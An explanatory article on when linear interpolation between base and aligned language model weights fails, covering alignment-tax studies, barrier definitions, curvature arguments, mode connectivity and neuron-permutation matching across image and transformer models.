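# When linear interpolation between base and aligned model weights breaks down

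## What is interpolation between a base and an aligned model, and what counts as a breakdown?

Linear interpolation between a base and an aligned language model means averaging the two models number by number. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. If two models share an architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, so researchers can compute a third model part of the way between them without further training. They do this mostly to recover abilities that alignment training has damaged.

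Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5 percent, and a loss of 3.0 to about 5 percent.

Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text. All later training is called post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to produce more of those that earn a high reward. When the reward comes from a model of human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The result of post-training is the aligned model. It follows instructions better, but is often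 somewhat worse than before at translation, reading comprehension or factual questions. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax and measure it as the drop in benchmark scores from the earlier model to the later one.

### The line between two models

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. A point on the line between the two models is

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_base + α·θ_aligned = θ_base + α·τ

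where α, the interpolation coefficient, runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the aligned model), and τ = θ_aligned − θ_base is the task vector, the list of all the changes that post-training made. Take a single weight that stood at 0.40 in the base model and at 0.52 in the aligned one. Its entry in τ is 0.12. At α = 0.25 the mixed model has 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.43 in that place, and at α = 0.5 it has 0.46. The same α applies to every other weight.

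Interpolation moves the weights in a straight line, but the model's behaviour may not change linearly, because a network multiplies weights together across its layers. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of either (2, 2) or (−2, −2), it multiplies the input by 4, but halfway between them the weights are (0, 0) and the output is always zero. Real fine-tuning moves weights far less than this, which is a large part of why interpolation works.

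### The case that made the method popular

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, did much to support averaging for language models. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion weights, to follow instructions, then ran RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method had ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks) and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then fell too.

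They compared averaging with other ways of limiting the damage: stopping early, penalising movement away from the starting weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes in the model's outputs. All of them reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging kept more of the old skills than nearly every other method. Mixing pretraining data back into RLHF beat averaging only on reading comprehension, even though the largest such run replayed 1.6 billion tokens from a pretraining set of 1.2 trillion.

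Lin and colleagues give exact figures only for a refinement that divides the network into three blocks of layers and fits a separate coefficient for each. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a model with seven billion weights. Its win rate on a helpfulness test judged by GPT-4 rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93, translation from 36.55 to 37.23, and common sense barely rose, from 66.34 to 66.55. These gains are modest, and they are measured only against the aligned model, not the model from before preference training.

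The α = 0 end in this study is the instruction-tuned model, so the result covers only the last stage of post-training, not the whole distance from the pretrained network. It is also unclear which model α weights in the experiments. The study recommends α = 0.2, and its formula applies α to the model after RLHF. But the plotted mixes with α between 0.2 and 0.4 earn rewards of roughly 6.6 to 7.0, near the top of a scale that runs from about 5 to 7. This suggests that α weighted the earlier model in the experiments. If so, the recommended setting is 0.8 on the scale defined above. Conventions vary across the literature, so a coefficient copied from one paper into another person's code can easily weight the wrong model.

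### Measuring a barrier

Most later work measures breakdown by adapting the error barrier that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues defined in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, fed each copy the training images in a different random order, and measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two sets of trained weights. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average of the errors at its two ends. If it was below 2 percent, they treated the networks as linearly mode connected (a "mode" is a solution that training has settled into).

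The plain average is harmless for twins of this kind because both endpoints have nearly the same error. Later definitions often include this condition. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), *Model Merging* (2026) and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) all state the formula only for endpoints with about equal loss.

A base and an aligned model will usually violate the condition, since post-training raises the loss on some kinds of text and lowers it on others. Suppose the loss on ordinary web text rises linearly from 2.0 at the base model to 3.0 at the aligned one. The highest loss on the line between them is 3.0 and the average of the two ends is 2.5, so the formula gives a barrier of 0.5 even though there is no hump. In general, the barrier is at least half the gap between the losses at the two ends, because the highest loss on the line is at least that of the worse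 end.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, repaired this by subtracting the straight line between the endpoint losses:

B = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1 − α)·L(θ_base) + α·L(θ_aligned)] }

L is the loss. The two terms cancel at both endpoints, so B is never negative, and it is zero when the loss never rises above the straight-line mix of the endpoint losses. Two models are linearly mode connected when B is close to zero. The two formulas agree when the endpoint losses are equal. Entezari and colleagues preferred theirs for unequal endpoint losses because it gives a barrier of zero when the loss changes linearly. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses the same definition.

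Song and Zheng's (2026) survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, gives another variant, which subtracts the loss of the worse endpoint. The invented curves below show how much the choice of variant matters.

| Loss at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Barrier against the straight line | Against the plain average | Against the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.25, 2.5, 2.75, 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
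| 2.0, 2.9, 2.95, 2.98, 3.0 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2.0, 2.6, 3.4, 3.3, 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The plain average gives the same value for the harmless first curve and for the second, where nine tenths of the damage occurs within a quarter of the path. Only the straight-line version distinguishes these two curves. The worse-end version is positive only in the last row, where the mix is worse than both models.

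The published work mixes these up. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studies lines from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, to versions fine-tuned on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The pretrained model does better on unfamiliar images, so the two endpoints have unequal losses there, yet the study defines instability using their plain average. Its test for a barrier measures the rise from the pretrained model's loss. Under either rule, a steady rise in loss towards a worse endpoint can count as an obstacle.

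### Four shapes of curve

A barrier is a single number, so it leaves out some of the information in the full curve. The scores in the next table are also invented, and represent accuracy on a benchmark where a useless model scores close to zero.

| Shape | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone trade-off | 70 | 66 | 62 | 57 | 52 | No |
| Interior peak | 60 | 65 | 68 | 67 | 64 | No |
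| Interior dip | 60 | 56 | 51 | 57 | 64 | Yes |
| Collapse | 60 | 35 | 1 | 30 | 64 | Yes |

In a monotone trade-off, the score only rises or only falls between the base model and the aligned one, and the user picks the mix they prefer. This is usually what happens during alignment training to skills the base model already had, and it isn't a breakdown. An interior peak, where some mix scores better than both models, is a benefit. An interior dip means that some mix scores worse than both. Collapse is an extreme dip in which the output becomes useless. Frankle and colleagues saw collapse in most of their image classifiers when the two copies began training from random weights, with the error between the trained copies rising to the level of random guessing.

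Some papers use "failure" more loosely. Abdollahpoorrostam compared nine fine-tuned versions of CLIP on a set of difficult images. For some, accuracy peaked partway along the line. For others, no mix beat both endpoints, which Abdollahpoorrostam calls a "failure mode". That label would also cover a monotone trade-off, which is what one would expect from a compromise. A positive barrier is not by itself a breakdown either. The second loss curve in the earlier table has a barrier of 0.65 but never gets worse than the aligned model. Judging whether the trade-off is a bad one requires a second curve, showing how much of the aligned behaviour has appeared by α = 0.25.

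The shape of the interpolation curve depends on what is measured, so one pair of models can have several. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on separate datasets into one that beat both on test loss but not on accuracy. In the RLHF study, averaging the whole network traded reward against reading comprehension, whereas averaging only the first eight of its 26 layers improved both.

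The spacing of the tested α values also matters. Kiss and colleagues found small accuracy peaks near each end of the line between independently trained image classifiers, after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. In their widest reported setting, accuracy about a tenth of the way along was 0.18 percentage points higher than at the nearer endpoint, but it dropped towards the middle. A test at α = 0.5 alone would miss that gain. Entezari and colleagues reported barriers only at the midpoint, after checking that this changed their values by less than 0.0001, but their pairs were near-equals trained on the same data. A base and an aligned model are less evenly matched, so there is no reason to expect the worst point to fall in the middle.

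### Three cases that share a name

"Interpolation" and "merging" cover at least three situations, and evidence from one does not automatically carry over to another.

The aligned model is trained from the base model, so interpolating between them involves a single task vector, and α only sets how much of it to apply. Since there is no second task vector for it to conflict with, a breakdown must come from how the network responds when only part of the vector is applied. The RLHF study and the CLIP interpolations are both of this kind.

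Two models tuned from the same base are siblings, with task vectors τ₁ and τ₂. Their midpoint is θ_base + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂, and the line between them does not normally pass through the base model. If both runs moved a weight by the same amount in the same direction, the midpoint keeps the full change, but equal moves in opposite directions cancel. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a pretrained image network twice on the same new task and found no barrier between the two resulting models. They took this as a sign that both had stayed in one basin, a region where straight lines between good models keep the loss low. On clip-art images, the siblings ended up 178 units apart in weight space, similar to the 157 units between a fine-tuned model and its parent.

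Merging many specialist models is no longer interpolation along a single line. Developers fine-tune copies of one base model for different tasks (code, mathematics, a language), then add the task vectors to the base with a coefficient on each. Song and Zheng describe this as a mainstream part of language-model development. A plain average of K specialists equals θ_base + (τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K, so with ten specialists each task vector is scaled to a tenth of its strength. A merged model can then lose a skill through dilution, even with no barrier on any line between its component models, or through interference, when the changes for one task damage another. Both can happen even if the line from base to aligned model is smooth.

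## Why should a straight line between two trained networks work at all?

Along the line between two models, the loss on a given text or task depends on a single number, α, however many weights the models have. We can write this loss as ℓ(α) = L(θ_base + ατ). Whether averaging works depends on how the curve ℓ(α) bends.

### Curvature and the barrier

Suppose first that the curve is a parabola:

ℓ(α) = ℓ(0) + gα + ½cα²

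Here g is the slope at the base model and c is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In terms of the weights, c = τᵀHτ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Multiplying H by τ on both sides gives the curvature in the direction post-training moved the weights.

At α = 1 the loss is ℓ(0) + g + ½c, so the straight-line mix of the endpoint losses is ℓ(0) + α(g + ½c). Subtracting the mix from the curve gives

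gap(α) = ½cα² − ½cα = −½α(1 − α)c

The slope cancels out of the gap, so a steep line is no more likely to have a barrier than a shallow one. The factor α(1 − α) peaks at ¼ when α = ½, so the gap never exceeds |c|/8. A barrier appears only when the curvature is negative, because the loss along the path is then above the mix rather than below it. The table shows this for a base model with a loss of 2.0 and an aligned model with a loss of 2.4 on the same text.

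| α | Straight mix | c = +0.8 | c = −0.8 | c = −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.025 | 2.175 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 2.225 | 2.375 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Barrier | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last column is the only one where some mix has a higher loss than both models. For a parabola, this requires negative curvature with a magnitude greater than twice the difference between the endpoint losses, here 0.8.

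The curvature of a real curve changes along the line. The formula still holds if c is replaced by a weighted average of the curvature along the whole line, with the most weight near the α in question. A barrier therefore requires negative curvature somewhere, but positive curvature elsewhere can outweigh a short stretch of it and prevent a barrier. *Merge-Friendly Post-Training Quantization for Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2025) therefore goes slightly too far in equating a zero barrier with a path that is flat or positively curved.

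The curvature c is also the squared length of τ times the curvature per unit of distance in τ's direction. Doubling an update's length therefore quadruples c if the curvature per unit of distance stays the same. A theorem in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) uses the same two quantities to bound how far the combined loss of two tasks can depart from a straight line. The bound depends on the sharpest curvature around each model and the distance between the models, plus higher-order remainders. Song and Zheng likewise point out that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are closer together, which tightens the guarantee.

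In *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Jung and Baik (2025) fine-tune each specialist so that its loss stays low even when its weights change slightly. They show that lowering the largest curvatures makes the combined loss more nearly linear. On a single line between two models, positive curvature is better than linearity, because it gives the mix a lower loss than the weighted average of the two models' losses. Flatness matters more when several task vectors are added together, because this moves each specialist's weights in directions its own training didn't cover.

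### Why small updates are safe

For a given input, the network produces logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Along the line they can be expanded in powers of α:

f(α) = f₀ + αf₁ + α²f₂ + α³f₃ + …

If τ is short, the first two terms dominate and the logits change almost linearly. Averaging the weights then gives nearly the same result as running both models and averaging their logits. The next-token loss is convex in the logits, so the loss at an average of two sets of logits is never more than the average of the two losses. Any loss barrier must therefore be very small, and this holds for each token separately, so it doesn't depend on the text used to measure the loss. The argument doesn't automatically extend to benchmark accuracy, which isn't convex in the logits.

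In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021), Lucas, Bae and colleagues split the Hessian of a squared-error loss into two parts. The first depends on how fast the network's outputs change with the weights, and it contributes a sum of squares to the curvature c, which is never negative. The second multiplies the network's remaining errors by the second derivatives of its outputs. Only this second part can make the curvature negative, and it is small when the outputs are nearly linear in the weights or the errors are small.

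Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, tested a version of this reasoning. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet many times with different settings and compared averaging two models' weights with averaging their logits. Leaving out a calibration constant, they derived

loss of averaged weights − loss of averaged logits ≈ ½α(1 − α)·(−ℓ″(α) + V)

where ℓ″ is the curvature at α. V is never negative, and it is large when the two models disagree and the averaged model is unsure of its answer. The curvature term has the same form as the gap derived above. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences once Wortsman and colleagues left out the models trained at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴. Those models lay far from the starting weights, where they did not expect the approximation to be tight.

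The approximation gets worse with distance because each further term in the expansion grows with a higher power of that distance. Doubling τ doubles f₁, quadruples f₂ and multiplies f₃ by eight. The earlier toy network of two multiplied weights is an example, with an input of 1 and both weights starting at 1.

| Change to each weight | Output along the line | α² term relative to α term, at α = 1 | Output at midpoint | Average of end outputs |
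|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.2α + 0.01α² | 5% | 1.1025 | 1.105 |
| 1 | 1 + 2α + α² | 50% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 + 20α + 100α² | 500% | 36 | 61 |

Averaging the weights is practically the same as averaging the outputs in the first row, but the two are largely unrelated in the last row. Deeper networks multiply more weights together, which introduces higher powers of α.

Lucas and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide network, trained on squared error with a small enough learning rate, the loss falls with high probability all the way along the line from the starting weights to the trained ones. This is because the total distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, which makes the higher-order terms negligible.

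Ordinary fine-tuning is not fully in this regime. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who replaced fine-tuned models with their linear approximations and found that performance dropped sharply. Fine-tuning evidently uses the nonlinear terms. Near-linearity explains why very small updates interpolate well, but interpolation can also be smooth for updates too large to be nearly linear, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

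### Lines from random weights

The first experiments used a line from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights, rather than a line between two trained networks. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the training loss along this line to find out whether training had to go around obstacles. They tested seven models, including MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers, a convolutional image network and a recurrent language model. In most cases the loss fell smoothly, in a shape they called approximately convex. For one digit classifier, they also measured the loss at 200 points in the first hundredth of the line and 200 in the last hundredth, and found no bumps.

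The exceptions included the convolutional network, which had a low loss barrier near its starting point, and a generative model, which had a separate dip partway along the line where the loss was still high. The generative model's training path went around that dip. Lines between two independently trained solutions also crossed regions of higher loss, and differences in the order of the neurons can contribute to this.

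Goodfellow and colleagues reproduced most of this with a network of two weights and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². Along the line from (0, 0) to the solution (1, 1), the loss is (1 − α²)², which falls steadily. Its curvature is negative until α ≈ 0.58, and it stays above the straight line between the endpoint losses until α ≈ 0.62, with a barrier of about 0.13. The loss can therefore fall steadily along a path that has a nonzero barrier. The solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but the loss at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), is 0.32.

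The distinction matters for larger networks. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated the test on three standard image classifiers, two trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The loss rarely rose, but it stayed close to its starting value until near the end of the line, and for the ImageNet network no decrease was visible before the final point. A curve that stays at 2.3 until α = 0.9 and then drops to 0.3 never rises, but its barrier against the straight mix is 1.8. In most work on lines from random weights, researchers check only whether the loss rises, so the successes and failures they report can't be read directly as barriers in the sense defined earlier.

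### Does distance predict failure?

Lucas and colleagues named this steady fall in loss "monotonic linear interpolation" and looked for conditions where it fails. They trained image classifiers, image-reconstruction networks and a small language model under many settings, then measured the training loss at 50 evenly spaced steps along each line, counting a run as a failure if the loss rose anywhere. Large learning rates, adaptive optimizers and batch normalization affected how often runs failed, while width, depth and activation function made little difference.

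The learning rate scales the size of each training step. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. Adam, an adaptive optimizer, also rescales the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using averages from the current batch. The table shows some of their results for small classifiers of digits and clothing, counting only runs that reached a training loss below 0.1.

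| Learning rate | SGD, batch norm | SGD, no batch norm | Adam, batch norm | Adam, no batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% of 20 | 0% of 4 | 17% of 24 | 0% of 24 |
| 0.01 | 0% of 24 | 0% of 12 | 83% of 24 | 0% of 12 |
| 0.1 | 0% of 24 | 20% of 20 | 100% of 16 | no qualifying runs |
| 1.0 | 83% of 24 | 0% of 4 | 100% of 4 | no qualifying runs |

Across all the learning rates tested, about 76 percent of the Adam runs with batch normalization failed, compared with 22 percent of the SGD runs. Without batch normalization, about 7 percent of the Adam runs and 5 percent of the SGD runs failed. Much of Adam's apparent effect in this sweep therefore depended on batch normalization, which language models generally do not use. The trend with learning rate was also weaker in larger image networks.

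Their evidence that distance matters came from further runs on digits, without batch normalization. Networks trained with SGD alone ended between 8 and 109 units from their starting weights, depending on the learning rate, and the loss fell steadily along every line. When the researchers switched to Adam after two epochs (passes through the data), the distance rose to at least about 345 units, and every line failed. They then separated the length of Adam's steps from their direction. The loss fell steadily along every line when they combined Adam's directions with SGD's step lengths, but every line failed when they combined SGD's directions with Adam's step lengths, which took the networks an average of 382 units from their starting weights.

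This is good evidence that step length, not direction, caused the failure in that network. But it is hard to reconcile with the sweep, where none of the 24 Adam runs without batch normalization failed at the same learning rate of 0.001. Longer steps also change things other than the final distance, such as which regions training passes through.

Lucas and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for why distance should matter. They measured how much the path of the network's outputs turns as α goes from 0 to 1. If the path turns less than 90 degrees in total and ends exactly at the target, squared error must fall the whole way. Greater distance tended to come with more turning, but in the larger image networks distance accounted for only about 40 percent of the variation in turning.

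Vlaar and Frankle (2021) directly tested the distance hypothesis in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10 ten times at each of three fixed learning rates. They measured distance relative to the size of the starting weights.

| Learning rate | Relative distance travelled | Test loss along the line |
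|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.22 | Falls steadily |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | Does not fall steadily |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | Falls steadily |

The networks whose weights moved furthest had no barrier, and Vlaar and Frankle concluded that distance is not a reliable indicator of failure. The middle learning rate also gave the best test accuracy, so a barrier along the line did not imply that the trained model was poor.

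The counterexample is limited in several ways. The paper describes the middle curve as a barrier in its discussion but as a plateau in its summary table. It reports test loss, whereas Lucas and colleagues used training loss. The distances, 0.88 and 1.03, are also close. Their squares differ by a factor of 1.37, so c would be the same for both if the longer path ran through a region with 27 percent less curvature per unit of distance. Finally, the learning rate is only one of the settings that determine how noisy training is.

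Even so, the result rules out a universal rule that more distance means a worse line. Lucas and colleagues' findings still support a tendency within one setup, where much longer steps can turn a smooth line into a broken one and short-distance runs were consistently safe. The curvature formula allows for both findings because c depends on the direction of the step as well as its length. In a small experiment, *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compares two penalties on movement during fine-tuning, one that treats all directions alike and one that weights them by the base model's curvature. At equal performance on each model's own task, merged models had a loss 0.014 to 0.021 lower with the curvature-weighted penalty. This gain from accounting for direction was small compared with the 0.323 gap between the base model and one trained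 jointly on both tasks.

Averaging can help even when the loss rises along part of the line. Lucas and colleagues describe a bowl-shaped loss in which training overshoots the bottom and stops on the far side. The loss along the line falls, then rises slightly just before α = 1. That counts as a failure of monotonic interpolation, but the curvature is positive throughout, the barrier is zero, and some mix has a lower loss than either endpoint.

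### Starting from a pretrained model

Random weights perform so badly that almost any move towards a trained network improves them, or at least does no harm. A base model already works, so models on the line between it and the aligned model could perform worse than it does.

Frankle showed how much the starting point can matter. After just 16 of 62,560 training steps, the loss along the line from the current weights to the final weights rose before it fell for both CIFAR-10 networks. The same happened for the ImageNet network at around step 256 of 112,590. These loss barriers disappeared later in training, after about 2,000 and 8,000 steps for the CIFAR-10 networks and 50,000 for the ImageNet network. Starting from a network that has trained for long enough seems safer than starting from one that has barely begun training, although the data and the task never changed in these runs.

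Pretraining on one task and fine-tuning on another is closer to how an aligned language model is made. When Vlaar and Frankle started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, the loss on the new task fell steadily along the line, whereas networks trained from scratch showed a plateau. But they used an initial learning rate of 0.001 for the pretrained networks and 0.1 for the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Earlier training can also raise the barrier, as training on random labels did in runs without weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero).

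Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, fine-tuned CLIP to read digits or estimate distances in street scenes, changing either the whole network or a single layer. As they moved along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, accuracy on the new task generally rose while accuracy on ImageNet fell. They suspect that failures are rarer in fine-tuning because people usually limit how far the weights move, but they did not test this by letting the weights move further.

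Starting from a good model may also explain why the trade-off can be favourable. If the base model sits at the bottom of a parabola for its old skills, and the aligned model at the bottom of another for its new behaviour, then the damage to old skills grows as α² while the remaining shortfall in new behaviour shrinks as (1 − α)². Halfway along, the interpolated model has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the benefit. At α = 0.8, the setting that the RLHF study by Lin and colleagues appears to recommend, it has 64 percent of the damage and 96 percent of the benefit.

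Real post-training meets these conditions only roughly. A base model minimises its average loss over a huge body of text, not its error on translation or reading comprehension, and reinforcement learning often stops well before the reward peaks. If the old-skill loss already slopes upwards at the base model, the damage grows in proportion to α even when α is small, which makes the trade-off between new and old skills worse. As τ grows, the two curves may also stop being parabolas.

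## How far does interpolation depend on a shared pretrained starting point?

Averaging two models weight by weight makes sense only if each weight does the same job in both. A network's architecture doesn't guarantee this, because two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes.

The smallest example is a network that computes the absolute value |x| with two neurons. Each neuron applies relu, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

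|x| = relu(1·x) + relu(−1·x)

The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Their input weights are (1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives (−1, 1), and the network still computes |x|. Interpolating between the two versions gives an output of |1 − 2α|·|x|. At the halfway point, both input weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x. The table gives the mean squared error for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

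| α | Input weights | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | \|x\| | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5·\|x\| | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5·\|x\| | 0.083 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | \|x\| | 0 |

So two networks that compute exactly the same function can have a large barrier between them.

Now suppose that two copies both start from (1, −1), and that training moves one to (1.2, −1) and the other to (1, −1.2). Their midpoint is (1.1, −1.1), and its output, 1.1·|x|, is the average of the two copies' outputs. The slopes differ slightly between the copies, but the same neuron handles positive inputs in both. A shared starting point helps because it keeps neurons matched. Without one, a match is very unlikely, because neurons can be reordered in many ways without changing the function a network computes. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 such orderings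 for a network with three layers of 512 neurons.

### How much training must two models share?

Identical starting weights put the two networks' neurons in the same order, but the neurons may not stay matched during training. Frankle and colleagues found that interpolation failed for most of their image classifiers when the two copies shared only random starting weights. They then trained one network for a while before copying it, and trained both copies to the end on differently ordered data. Every network reached a point in training after which its copies could be interpolated with little or no increase in test error.

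| Network | Data | Split point from which copies stay connected | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the random starting weights | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at the split and gave the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a full-length training run. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the pattern depended on the state of the network at the split.

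Pretraining on a different task can also provide this shared period of training. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between image networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model. When they trained pairs of networks from scratch on the same tasks, they found clear barriers, even when both networks began with the same random weights. On clip art, the weights of the pair trained from scratch ended 822 units apart, against 178 for the fine-tuned pair. On chest X-rays, the two distances were much closer to each other, at 255 and 200, so distance alone explains the barriers poorly.

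The networks trained from scratch had also learned different features. On the X-rays, a similarity score for an early group of layers was 0.82 between two fine-tuned networks and 0.009 between two trained from scratch. This score ignores the order of the neurons, so the two networks trained from scratch must differ in more than neuron order.

Language models seem to need little shared pretraining for interpolation to work. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) pretrained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and saved it at several points. From each checkpoint they fine-tuned two copies, starting from slightly different weights, on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Once pretraining had passed 6,250 steps, accuracy no longer dropped when interpolating between the copies. That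 many steps took about 5 percent of the computation used to train BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor.

The shared starting point has to include the weights being trained. Qin and colleagues also tested adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen pretrained model, in this case the text model T5. Interpolating between two sets of adapters lowered accuracy only slightly when both began with the same random weights, but sharply when they began with different ones, even though the frozen part of the model was identical throughout. This would be expected if pretraining had fixed the roles of T5's own neurons but not those of the new modules. Qin and colleagues suggest that the small number of trainable weights may also contribute, since adapters train only about 2 percent as many weights as full fine-tuning.

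### Fine-tuned copies that land in different basins

Models fine-tuned from the same fully pretrained model don't always end up in the same basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Some pairs had large loss barriers between them.

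Some copies had learned the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share the same words. By that rule, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat". Juneja and colleagues took the five copies that did best on a test designed to expose this shortcut and the five that did worst. Copies within each group were well connected to one another, but barriers separated the two groups, even on ordinary MNLI examples where the shortcut mostly works. The researchers also found similar clusters on a task about recognising duplicate questions. Longer training rarely moved a copy out of its cluster unless the copy was already near the boundary.

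Reordered neurons are probably not the cause. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head (a component that looks up information elsewhere in the text), and it left every neuron where it was. The copies' neurons had stayed matched, but the copies still learned incompatible ways of doing the task.

Qin and colleagues saw no such split when they fine-tuned T5 on the same dataset. But they used a different model, and with only three runs averaged per setting, they could easily have missed a smaller cluster.

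For alignment, the finding is a reason for caution about averaging two models fine-tuned from the same base. It is weaker evidence about interpolating between the base and one fine-tuned model, because loss can stay level from the base to each model and still rise along the straight line between the two.

### Undoing the reordering

If independently trained networks differed only in the order of their neurons, researchers could reorder one to match the other and then average their weights. In the two-neuron example, the input weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a dot product of −2. Swapping the second network's neurons raises it to 2, because the weights now match. Ainsworth and colleagues search for the ordering with the largest dot product across the whole network. Finding the best ordering exactly is NP-hard, so they reorder one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until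 nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes. They also tried matching neurons by their activity on the training data, and learning an ordering that lowers the loss at the midpoint.

All three methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed the barrier between ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than normal. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67 percent. A barrier remained between networks of ordinary width, either because the search missed a suitable ordering or because the networks differ in other ways. Kiss and colleagues report that the original result, in networks with layer normalization, needed 16 to 32 times the baseline width. Later work extended the result to other kinds of normalization.

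Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have other symmetries besides neuron order. An attention head multiplies a query vector by a key vector to calculate how much tokens matter to one another. Flipping the sign of all the weights that produce both vectors leaves the product unchanged, but the midpoint between the original and flipped weights is zero. More generally, a matching transformation of the keys can cancel any invertible transformation of the queries.

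In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) use these symmetries to connect independently trained language models. They first match attention heads and neurons by their weights. Then they use gradient descent to adjust the remaining transformations of both models, lowering the loss along the line between them without changing what either model computes. The table shows barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

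| Pair | Difference in training data | Barrier before matching | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | duplicates kept or removed | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | duplicates kept or removed | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| 1.8B models from Hugging Face | educational web pages or a mixed collection | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B and its "twin" | not specified | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Matching by weights alone did nothing for Pythia-1B, where the barrier went from 4.60 to 4.75. The learned transformations did nearly all the work.

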